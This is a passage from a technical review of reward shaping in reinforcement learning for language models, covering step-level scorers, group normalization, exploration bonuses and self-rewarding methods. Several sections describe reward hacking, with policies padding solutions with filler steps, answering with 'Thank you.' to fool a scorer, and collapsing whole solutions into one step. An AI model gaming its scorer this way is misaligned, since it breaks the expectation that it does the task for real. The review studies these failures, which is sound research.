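Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On MATH-500, it reached the same accuracy as training with verifiable rewards in about 30 percent as many steps. Final accuracy was about equal. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.6 percent with step scores alone and 43.8 with verifiable rewards, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 40.3 and 40.6. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show any later decline. One of the five benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes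 its score by 3.3 points.

Adding filler steps gains almost nothing under PURE, although the approximation leaves a small incentive to do so. If five steps score 0.80 each, adding ten that score 0.90 raises the weighted total from 0.80 to about 0.84. If the solution contains a clearly bad step, even that gain disappears, because that step gets nearly all the weight.

PURE does not satisfy the theorem either. The minimum differs from one answer to another, so it changes what the policy aims for.

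### Paying for a better chance of success

Most step scores measure correctness, but even a filler step can be correct. The ideal potential instead measures the chance of success, so a change in it shows whether a step helped. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, measure this chance directly, without a process reward model. They cut a chain of reasoning at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", which tend to mark a new step. At each cut they insert a marker that ends the reasoning, have the policy write several answers, and calculate the share that are correct. A step's basic bonus is the change in this share.

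If a step restates what the policy already knows, accuracy should stay the same and the step earns no bonus. A step that introduces an error lowers accuracy, and the policy is penalized. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy. Since the task reward measures final accuracy, these bonuses largely repeat the task reward, spread across the steps.

However, most steps leave the share unchanged, and Yue and colleagues found the resulting bonus too sparse. When a step makes no clear difference, they look ahead a limited number of steps for the next real change and give the earlier step a discounted copy of it. With these copies, the bonuses no longer add up to the net change in the share. Suppose the share stays at 0.2 for three steps and jumps to 0.8 on the fourth, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The four bonuses are about 0.44, 0.49, 0.54 and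 0.60, which total 2.06, but the share rose by only 0.6. In principle, a policy could collect extra bonus by going wrong in one step and recovering slowly, which would recreate the loop in the bicycle example.

The reported results show no sign of this exploit. To shorten reasoning, Yue and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model using PPO and their bonuses. Its average output on AIME24 competition problems fell from 12,605 tokens to 7,065, while accuracy went from 28.8 to 29.2 percent. PPO without the bonuses reduced the length only to 11,111 tokens. With the basic bonus but no copies, the length was 8,638, so the copies helped in practice even though they weaken the theory. The method requires known answers and has to generate several extra answers at every cut.

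Process advantage verifiers, which Setlur and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn to predict such changes instead of measuring them each time. They estimate how much a step alters the chance that a separate model, the prover, will finish the solution correctly. A very strong prover would succeed after almost any step and a very weak one would fail after almost any step, so neither would help distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

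### When the scorer is wrong

The theorem allows the potential to be wrong only because the task reward still defines the goal. Without a task reward, a potential-based bonus with a final potential of zero would give every answer to a prompt the same total, so the policy would have nothing to learn. PURE can train a policy on step scores alone because its total varies with the answer, but the scorer then defines the goal, and its mistakes become part of that goal.

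Limiting the total reward does not correct the scorer's mistakes. Clip treats a false step that scores 0.95 the same as a sound one. Delta gives the false step more credit than a sound step that scores 0.80. Under PURE, a solution with one disastrous error can earn a high return if the scorer misses the error. For the policy's later "Thank you." replies to earn a high return, the scorer had to overrate only one line.

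Such mistakes are hard to rule out before training starts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token texts, and a scorer learns from a tiny fraction of them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as the policy learns, the scorer has to score texts increasingly unlike its training examples. Even a slight rewording creates a new state, which helps explain why scores can change noticeably even when the meaning stays the same.

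## Normalizing the bonus: what it repairs and what it breaks

A fixed weight β keeps a bonus in proportion to the task reward only if the bonus stays on the same scale, and most bonuses don't. The scale of a prediction error depends on the network that produces it, so the error may average 5 in one game and 0.05 in another. It also shrinks as the predictor learns. With β at 0.1 and a task reward of 1, a bonus of 5 adds 0.5 at every step, while a bonus of 0.05 adds 0.005. Normalization rescales or recenters the bonus using statistics gathered during training so that the same β can work in both games, but some forms of it also change which behavior earns the most reward.

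### Running statistics for exploration bonuses

In random network distillation, Burda and colleagues divide each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. Estimating it from returns instead of single bonuses makes sense because training computes advantages from returns.

They also normalize the observations by subtracting a running mean, dividing by a running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5. The fixed target network cannot adapt to badly scaled inputs, so without this step its outputs might hardly differ from one screen to the next.

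Burda and colleagues also estimate the value of the bonus and of the task reward separately, then add the two estimates, so they can treat the end of a game differently for each reward. Future bonuses still count after "game over", because a new room is just as new if the agent finds it in the next game. If they dropped to zero at death, the agent would avoid a risky jump toward a hidden room, even though dying only means playing back to the same spot. The task reward stops at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

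Estimating the value of the task reward and the bonus separately also allows a different discount factor for each. Burda and colleagues got their best results with 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus, and raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 hurt performance. Letting the bonus continue across games increased the number of rooms the agent found in Montezuma's Revenge, but its score stayed about the same. When both rewards stopped at "game over", two value estimates did slightly worse than one.

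Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, tested normalization across eight exploration bonuses. They trained agents in Super Mario Bros without the task reward and in a grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door. They divided the bonus by a running standard deviation, rescaled it by its minimum and maximum, or left it unchanged. With almost every bonus, agents failed to explore unless it was normalized. In Super Mario Bros, minimum-maximum scaling was more robust than dividing by the standard deviation for most bonuses. Random network distillation scored zero in that game without running normalization of its observations, as Burda and colleagues' explanation would predict.

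Unlike Burda and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues found that two value estimates worked better than one trained on the summed rewards. They tested this in a maze where an agent with only the task reward never reached the goal. When the maze changed every episode and was sometimes easy, that agent succeeded half the time, and adding bonuses did not significantly improve the results.

### Step scores relative to the group

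Language model training usually normalizes rewards using statistics from a group of answers to the same question, as GRPO does. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for step scores, which standardizes all the scores in the group and credits each token with the sum of the standardized scores from its step onward. If the scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 0.95 becomes +1.5 and a score of 0.6 becomes −2. A filler step with a score of 0.6 therefore lowers the total instead of raising it.

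Gao and colleagues tried this normalization on the process reward that had led their policy to write filler:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH, most probable tokens (%) | Accuracy on MATH, sampled tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Task reward + normalized step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Task reward + normalized step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

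With raw scores, training collapsed within one epoch. Normalization delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Gao and colleagues report the instability without tracing its cause. A likely cause is that the sum still has no upper limit. In the example above, "Understand pattern." with its score of 0.98 would be worth +1.8, and ten such lines would be worth +18. As filler spreads, the average score rises, which tends to lower the gain from each line, but the standard deviation also shrinks, which raises it. With an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the same line would be worth +3.

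*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) also standardizes scores over every step of every attempt, but it gives each step only its own standardized score and the advantage from the final outcome. Extra steps therefore cannot add to the credit of earlier steps.

### Solutions packed into one step

Subtracting an average can also make a policy write too few steps. Rahman and colleagues saw this with their global step-reward, which gives each correct step of an n-step solution 1/n and each incorrect one −1/n. A fully correct solution totals 1 whatever its length, which should discourage padding. But when they trained without a penalty on steps, the policy put whole solutions inside a single pair of step tags.

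In a group with one single-step solution and one ten-step solution, both fully correct, the eleven step rewards are one 1 and ten 0.1s, with an average of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.26.

| | Single-step solution | Ten-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total before normalization | 1 | 1 |
| Normalized reward per step | +3.16 | −0.32 |
| Total after normalization | +3.16 | −3.16 |

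Training now favors the one-step solution and discourages the ten-step one, although both are right. The step-level part has a weight of only 20 percent, but that still leaves +0.63 at the start of the one-step solution and −0.63 at the start of the ten-step one. If every final verdict in the group is favorable, nothing offsets this difference.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to the division by n, since the step in a one-step solution earns 1 while each step in a longer solution earns less. The totals before normalization show that this is only part of the explanation. The preference for short solutions appears when training subtracts the same 0.18 from every step, once for the short solution and ten times for the long one. Dividing by the standard deviation then increases that preference.

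Whether training favors more or fewer steps depends on the sign of the average. If both solutions were wrong throughout, the single step would get −3.16 and the ten steps would total +3.16, so training would favor more steps. The policy still ended up with one step, probably because that was safe under the process reward model, which split the tagged text into several parts on its own and usually marked the first part correct.

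Cheng and colleagues encountered the same failure in PURE when they subtracted a baseline at each step, equal to the average process reward per step in the other solutions. Suppose two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.8, but one has two steps and the other has eight. The baseline for the eight-step solution is 0.4, subtracted eight times, so its total falls to −2.4. The baseline for the two-step solution is 0.1, subtracted twice, so its total falls only to +0.6. Their policy eventually wrote one step with an enormous number of tokens, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score.

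They corrected this by subtracting a baseline once from the return at each token, instead of once for every remaining step:

A_t = G_t − b

Here G_t is the sum of the process rewards still to come at token t. The baseline b is the sum of G over all tokens of another solution, divided by the maximum length N (8,192 tokens) and averaged over the other solutions in the group. Suppose the two solutions in the example have 200 and 800 tokens, and G_t is 0.8 at every token of both. The baseline is then 0.08 for the short solution and 0.02 for the long one, and their advantages are 0.72 and 0.78. Splitting a solution into more steps no longer lowers its advantage.

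The baseline in this example is too small to center the advantages, so training would make both solutions more likely. Cheng and colleagues accept this because dividing by N instead of each solution's own length avoids a bias toward certain lengths.

### When the weight cancels out

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make β irrelevant. If every attempt at a task fails, only the weighted bonuses differ, and the advantage of attempt i is

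(β·s_i − β·s̄) / (β·σ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

where s_i is the attempt's unweighted bonus, s̄ the group's average and σ_s its standard deviation. Four failed attempts with weighted bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. At a tenth of the weight, they get the same advantages.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the consequences on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text. The policy had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes sum to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the bonus adds at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

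Even so, the bonus cut the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 49.5 percent to 1.0 percent. The policy predicted its observations perfectly but used up all 50 steps without finishing the task. Bonus weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all led to collapse. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success rose to 51.6 percent. With the same change but no bonus, it was 52.6 percent, so the bonus still did not help.

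The limit on the total gave no protection because this training code standardizes individual steps rather than whole episodes. It pools up to 200 step rewards from four attempts, and a single step's change in accuracy can be large relative to the rest of the pool even when the changes sum to almost nothing. Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, both positive and negative. A telescoping bonus, like those in the previous section, can lose its bound in the same way.

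Wang used a rule-based check rather than a language model critic, but the cancellation follows algebraically for any bonus added before the division. Whether the cancellation ruins training also depends on whether the policy can exploit the bonus. A random bonus with the same variance lowered success to 23.4 percent without causing the same collapse. Wang ran most of these variants only once, but eleven separate runs with the prediction bonus and unmodified normalization collapsed.

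*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) presents the same cancellation as an advantage, because process rewards can then distinguish attempts with identical outcomes. When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, process rewards are the only information available, but the division magnifies even trivial differences between them, as it can in step inflation.

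### Normalizing several rewards together

Adding the rewards before normalizing also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, reward combinations with the same weighted total are indistinguishable once the rewards are added. A correct answer with poor step scores can therefore get the same advantage as a wrong answer with excellent ones.

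Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results, so an answer that earns both rewards gets +1.41. They then normalize over the whole batch to keep the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for ordinary GRPO, and 80.7 percent of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3 percent.

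One mathematics experiment combined a reward for correctness with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.4 percent on AIME problems when trained with separate normalization of the two rewards, and 23.1 percent when trained with GRPO. The model scored 29.8 percent before this training, so separate normalization did not improve accuracy, but it reduced the share of answers over the limit from 91.5 to 6.5 percent.

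Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without the standard deviation, the change that fixed the failure in Wang's agents. The model never learned the required format, and 0 percent of its outputs were correct. The two results may have the same explanation. When all answers to a question are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences in format into full-sized advantages. This helps if the smaller reward measures something the designer wants for its own sake, such as format. But if the smaller reward is a bonus meant only to help with learning, magnifying it can lead the model to optimize for the bonus itself.

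Separate normalization restores the effect of the weight β, because β multiplies the bonus after the division. But it also removes information about how much the bonuses differed. If a language model critic scores two answers 0.90 and 0.91, they get the same normalized scores as two answers scored 0.10 and 0.90. This may be why the method only partly helped Wang's agents. They did not collapse, but they succeeded 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.5 percent without a bonus.

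*PAPO* (2026) restricts the comparison further. It normalizes the outcome reward over all answers but the process reward only among correct ones, so a wrong answer cannot gain from a high process score. A correct answer can still rank below a wrong one. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and seven of those have a process score of 1 while the eighth has 0. The eighth gets +1 for its outcome and −2.65 for its process, a total of −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1.

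Other methods change the division. *PRPO* (2026) subtracts the mean from process rewards but does not divide by the standard deviation, to avoid distorting their scale relative to the outcome. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the summed reward but replaces its standard deviation with a measure based on the correlations between rewards, because large rewards that rise and fall together can otherwise suppress the signal from small ones.

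Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, point out that separate normalization still spreads each advantage evenly over the answer, even when the reward depends on only a few tokens. They measure how much each token's probabilities change when the policy is given what the verifier checked, and shift the advantage toward the tokens whose probabilities change most.

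### Which normalizations change the goal

Subtracting a baseline once from the return leaves the average policy update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the action. PURE's corrected baseline meets this condition because it comes only from the other solutions. The per-step version fails because training subtracts the baseline at every step, and the policy controls the number of steps. Adding a constant to every bonus would be harmless for Burda and colleagues' agent, whose bonuses never end, but not for a language model that can end its text.

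Dividing all bonuses by the same positive number preserves their ranking and only changes the effective β. If the divisor varies by question, it also changes how much weight each question gets, and it can cancel β within a group.

| Normalization | Effect beyond scale |
|---|---|
| Divide all bonuses by one running standard deviation | None on the ranking of bonuses; their weight against the task reward shifts as the estimate changes |
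| Subtract the other answers' average return once | None on the average update |
| Subtract an average from every step, then add up the steps | Rewards fewer steps if the average is positive, more if it is negative |
| Add the rewards, then divide by the group's standard deviation | Hides how the total was made up; cancels β when task rewards are equal |
| Normalize each reward separately within the group | Keeps β, but gives small and large differences in the bonus the same overall size |
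| Normalize process scores among correct answers only | Makes the process reward conditional on a correct answer |

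## Bonuses that change during training: fading, drift, feedback loops and annealing

Normalization can keep the average size of a bonus steady, but an exploration bonus still shrinks wherever the agent has already been. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) describes the bonus as a consumable resource. An agent uses it up along the path to an unexplored area and may then have no reason to take that path again.

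### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a failure they call detachment. In their example, the agent starts every episode between two mazes, one to the west and one to the east. It enters the west maze first, and the bonus leads it about halfway through. Random variation in its behavior then takes it into the east maze, which is all new, and it explores that maze to the end. The far half of the west maze still offers plenty of bonus, but the near half, which leads there, offers almost none. The policy network has probably forgotten the route as well, because training on new situations tends to overwrite what a network learned about old ones.

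Slowly restoring the bonus would give the agent a reason to return, but the same sequence could then repeat. Retraining on stored experience could preserve the route, but only if the store is large enough to still contain the route when the agent needs it.

In derailment, the bonus draws the agent back to a promising place, but the random changes to its actions that help it discover something new there can also throw it off course on the way. Suppose the route takes 100 exact actions and a single wrong one ruins the attempt. If the agent gets each action wrong 5 percent of the time, it arrives in only 0.6 percent of attempts. At 1 percent, it arrives in 37 percent of attempts, but then it hardly explores after arriving.

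### Return first, then explore

Go-Explore separates the two activities. It keeps an archive of the places that the agent has reached, together with the actions that led there. To keep the archive manageable, the basic version shrinks each game screen to 11 × 8 gray pixels and treats screens that then look identical as one place. Exploration repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those with few visits.
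2. Return to it without any random exploration.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

The archive prevents detachment because it keeps the route available after the bonus would have faded. Returning without random actions prevents derailment. In these experiments, the algorithm returned by restoring a saved state of the game. This method produces sequences of actions instead of a policy, so a later phase trains a network to imitate the best sequences under random disturbances.

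On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier agents with exploration bonuses. Those agents had never scored above zero on Pitfall, a game with even rarer rewards. Go-Explore averaged 59,494 there when its archive used the character's position and room number. Part of the advantage probably comes from restoring saved states, which an agent outside a simulator cannot do.

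In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) also compared Go-Explore with a count-based bonus on a simulated robot arm that has to put an object on a particular shelf. The agent with the bonus used the same division into places as Go-Explore, but found no task reward in a billion frames of training, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase used to find successful sequences for all four shelves. The agent received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment.

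Go-Explore differs from these agents in several parts, so the comparisons do not show how much each part contributes. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested one part by running the same algorithm with and without exploration after the return. The agent returned using a learned policy instead of restoring a saved state. Exploring after the return helped in three grid environments and two control tasks. In a grid with four rooms, the agent without post-return exploration had barely entered the farthest room after 200,000 steps, while the agent with it had visited the first three rooms extensively and was exploring the last.

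### When the bonus does not fade

The bonus from a frozen language model critic like RELC's does not shrink with repetition. The policy therefore cannot use it up along a path, so detachment in its original form does not apply. Detachment could still occur when researchers补 add exploration bonuses such as pseudo-counts or random network distillation to language model training, because those bonuses fade.

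Derailment has a partial counterpart in language model training, because a policy that samples every token at random may fail to reproduce a long solution it has found once. But a trainer can return the policy to any earlier point exactly by supplying the first part of the old solution and letting the policy continue. Gao et al. and Yue et al. already continue truncated solutions to score individual steps. An agent that sends email or edits a live website is harder to return to an earlier state.

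Because the bonus does not fade, a policy that finds a way of writing the language model critic scores highly is more likely to stick with it for too long. The bonus gives it no incentive to try another. If all the answers in a GRPO group score equally well, the bonus contributes nothing to the update, so it does not push the policy back toward variety.

One way to measure variety is to see how much a policy gains from repeated attempts. If it always gave the same answer to a problem, 16 attempts would solve no more problems than one. Rahman and colleagues report both figures for their ScalePRM policies on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the averages:

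| Training | Correct per attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 34.6 | 50.0 |
| Verifiable rewards | 41.4 | 59.5 |
| Frozen process reward model, step labels only | 40.3 | 57.9 |
| Frozen process reward model with written reasons | 45.2 | 61.9 |

The columns differ by 15 to 18 points in every row, so training on a frozen scorer did not make the policy settle on one answer per problem. These runs used the format rules that stopped the policy from appending an easier problem. The figures cover only final answers, and a policy could reach different answers in the same style.

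Variety is not a reliable sign of healthy training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with verifiable rewards on only eight problems. They measured variety by having a language model group the responses by meaning, then calculating how evenly the responses were spread across the groups. The Llama model kept more variety than the Qwen models but improved less on new mathematics problems. Many of its correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them. When the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama's advantage in variety disappeared.

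### Outputs that the scorer can no longer judge

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reports that reward models often become less accurate when problems change in subject or difficulty, or when solutions change in format. Reinforcement learning alone can change the format of solutions.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline on programming tasks. Its language model critic reads a program and proposes a test the program will probably fail. With a frozen critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds. The tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the policy learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs or leaving things out. When the critic kept training along with the policy, the share stayed above 39 percent.

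Their other task was writing short biographies. Here the language model critic picks out one claim that is probably false, and an external validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is true, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. Each fault that the critic proposes is in effect a scoring rubric written for that output, so the rubrics change as the policy does. Wu and colleagues compared four versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

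| Version | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Validator replaced by random labels | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

Training with the frozen critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts, but partly because the policy stated fewer facts, both correct and incorrect. Training both models increased the number of correct facts. The validator's decisions help explain the difference. It soon rejected about 81 percent of the frozen critic's accusations, but only about 60 percent of the trained critic's late in training. The policy had learned to avoid the faults that the frozen critic looked for, so most of the statements that critic flagged were true.

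### Training the language model critic too

Retraining a language model critic can correct errors that an unchanging scorer would keep repeating. A reply such as "Thank you." could fool the critic for a while, but it would then appear among the critic's training examples with the correct label. Something other than the policy and the critic must supply that label. PRIME and RL-Tango, which also update their scorers during training, use known final answers, while Wu and colleagues use the validator. The last row of their table shows that training with random labels left the policy slightly worse than before.

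The number of checks can still be modest because the language model critic decides what to check. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that got 88.9 percent of its facts right in eight-sentence biographies after about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent after about 439,000.

Training two models together also makes the reward less stable. An untrained critic gives poor guidance, and in this run the share of correct facts first fell from 65.3 to 64.1 percent. After the critic improved, the share recovered and kept rising. Someone who judged the method by its first round might have stopped too early.

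The reward for the same text can also change from one round to the next. A value network trained on scores from an earlier round may then give misleading estimates, and the simple guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies unless the formula accounts for changes in the potential. A critic that looks for new weaknesses may also stop checking old ones. If a policy learns to get birth dates right and the critic moves on to job titles, nothing rewards correct birth dates any longer, and the policy may gradually forget them, much as the agent forgets the west maze. This would be a form of detachment, although the biography results show no sign of it.

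Retraining the scorer has not shown a clear advantage over using a well-protected frozen one in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues list their results next to published ones for RL-Tango and PRIME, whose scorers keep learning from correct answers. On the five benchmarks that all three report, RL-Tango averages 49.5 percent, Rahman and colleagues' best frozen process reward model 48.9 percent, and PRIME 44.4 percent. These are separate experiments with different training procedures, so differences of this size are weak evidence about retraining itself. They do show that a frozen scorer with format rules can compete with retrained ones.

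### Rewards that the policy supplies to itself

A policy can also score its own outputs. The scorer then changes with every policy update, as a retrained language model critic does, but no validator or known answer corrects it.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the policy's confidence as its only reward. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities p are from a uniform distribution, in which all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For each token, the score is

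−(1/V) · [ log(V·p₁) + log(V·p₂) + … + log(V·p_V) ]

The reward, called self-certainty, is the average of this score over the whole text. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Averaging prevents the policy from collecting more reward simply by adding tokens. But the score has no upper limit, and the policy can raise it by becoming more confident in the answers it already gives.

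Agreement among samples is another such reward. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) samples several answers to each problem from the policy, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every output that matches it. If nine of 16 outputs give the answer 12 and seven give 15, training favors 12 even if 15 is correct.

Both methods produced good early results. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards:

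| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K, grade-school mathematics (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Known answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Agreement among samples | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding known answers in mathematics and much better in programming, which was not part of this training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty carries over better because it rewards the whole reasoning process and not only the result. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that with TTRL, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's majority answer over 64 samples rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent on MATH-500.

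### What happened in longer runs

Rahman and colleagues tried both rewards in the ScalePRM experiments. When the reward was agreement among 16 samples, accuracy at first matched that of training on known answers. It collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When the reward was self-certainty, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also collapsed after 150 steps, while the training reward kept rising as the policy became confident in wrong answers.

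The number of training steps may explain much of the disagreement with the earlier results. Zhao and colleagues used 128 problems per update, so one pass through their 7,500 problems takes about 59 updates. They limited a separate run on programming problems to 50 updates. Runs of that length end before the point where the ScalePRM policies failed.

The results also depend on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested self-certainty and agreement rewards on several Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training problems. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Agreement improved only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. A 3-billion-parameter general Qwen model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single response.

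They made agreement work for a Llama model by training it before reinforcement learning, first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. But mathematical pretraining does not guarantee success, because the ScalePRM policy that collapsed was also a Qwen2.5-Math model.

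He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), whose team includes the lead author of TTRL, reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Across the self-supplied rewards they tested, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. They argue that all these rewards sharpen the policy's initial preferences, which helps only when its most confident answers are usually right. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, so they still recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a limited set of test problems.

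Training on the result of a majority vote can make the next vote more one-sided, whether or not the winning answer is correct. Suppose a policy gives answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent. In a vote among 16 samples, A wins about 79 percent of the time if ties are broken at random. If training then raises A's share to 70 percent, A wins about 95 percent of votes.

The KL penalty does little to stop this at the usual weights. For a reward of 1 and a penalty weight of λ, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the rewarded answer by e^{1/λ}. Zhao and colleagues used λ = 0.005, which makes the factor e²⁰⁰. Any answer that the original policy gives reasonably often could therefore become practically certain if it won every vote.

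### Why wrong votes can help at first

Rewarding agreement can teach a policy to solve problems whose majority answer was wrong, which suggests that it does more than reinforce existing answers. Wilson and colleagues observed this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as they would expect from resampling alone.

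They explain this by looking at a whole batch of problems. All problems share the same network parameters, so the model's output on each problem changes mostly because of the other problems in the batch. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of that change. In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes share a direction and add up.

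Wilson and colleagues then compared the update from each reward with the update from known answers. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction after correcting for sampling noise, and a negative value means that the reward pushes away from correct answers. Sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1. These are some of their results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Agreement with the direction from known answers |
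|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| Known answers, with 20 percent of rewards flipped at random | 1.011 |
| Known answers, with 20 percent flipped according to response length | 0.287 |
| Known answers, with 31 percent flipped according to response length | −0.129 |
| A general reward model | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 0.902 |

Direct measurements support the distinction between random and systematic scoring errors, since the same error rate was harmless when the errors were random and very damaging when they followed a rule. This also suggests a weakness of language model critics, whose preference for a certain tone or format can affect every problem in a batch. The reward model's value of 0.982 is close to 1, but Wilson and colleagues measured it before training. The effect of a small shared preference can add up over many updates, and the policy may find outputs on which the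 preference matters much more.

Their results are compatible with a later collapse. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single sampled answer on MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with votes and 26 points with known answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with votes, but reached 84.5 percent with known answers. Training with votes mainly made the policy give its preferred answer more consistently. Over the nine training steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

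Freezing the votes would remove the feedback loop, but it could weaken training. Votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy, yet they produced much less of the useful update.

### Annealing the bonus

Exploration bonuses partly anneal themselves because they fade. A frozen language model critic's scores can stay large until the last step, so a trainer who wants their influence to decline has to lower the weight β. Three schedules are common, where β₀ is the starting weight and t the training step:

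- Linear: β = β₀(1 − t/T), which reaches zero at step T.
- Exponential: β = β₀·e^{−t/τ}, which falls quickly at first and never quite reaches zero. A larger τ makes the decline slower.
- Cutoff: β stays at β₀ until a chosen step and then drops to zero.

Once β is zero, the task reward alone determines which policy is best, even if the bonus contained errors. Training may still not find that policy, because it continues from parameters the bonus has already shaped.

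Suppose the policy has learned to answer every mathematics problem with "Thank you." Once the bonus is gone, GRPO has no learning signal until the policy produces a correct solution by chance. If the probability of attempting a solution has fallen to one in a million, a trainer who samples 512 outputs per step will see an attempt about once every 2,000 steps.

Less harmful habits can also persist. A padded solution with the right answer earns the same verifiable reward as a short one, so the task reward does not discourage padding. A KL penalty toward the original model or a restart from an earlier checkpoint could help in both cases.

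GRPO can also cancel the schedule. When all outputs in a group have the same task reward, β drops out of the advantages, so the bonus keeps its full influence until β reaches zero. An exponential schedule never reaches zero, so it would need a final cutoff. A linear schedule would lower β gradually, but in these groups it would behave much like a cutoff.

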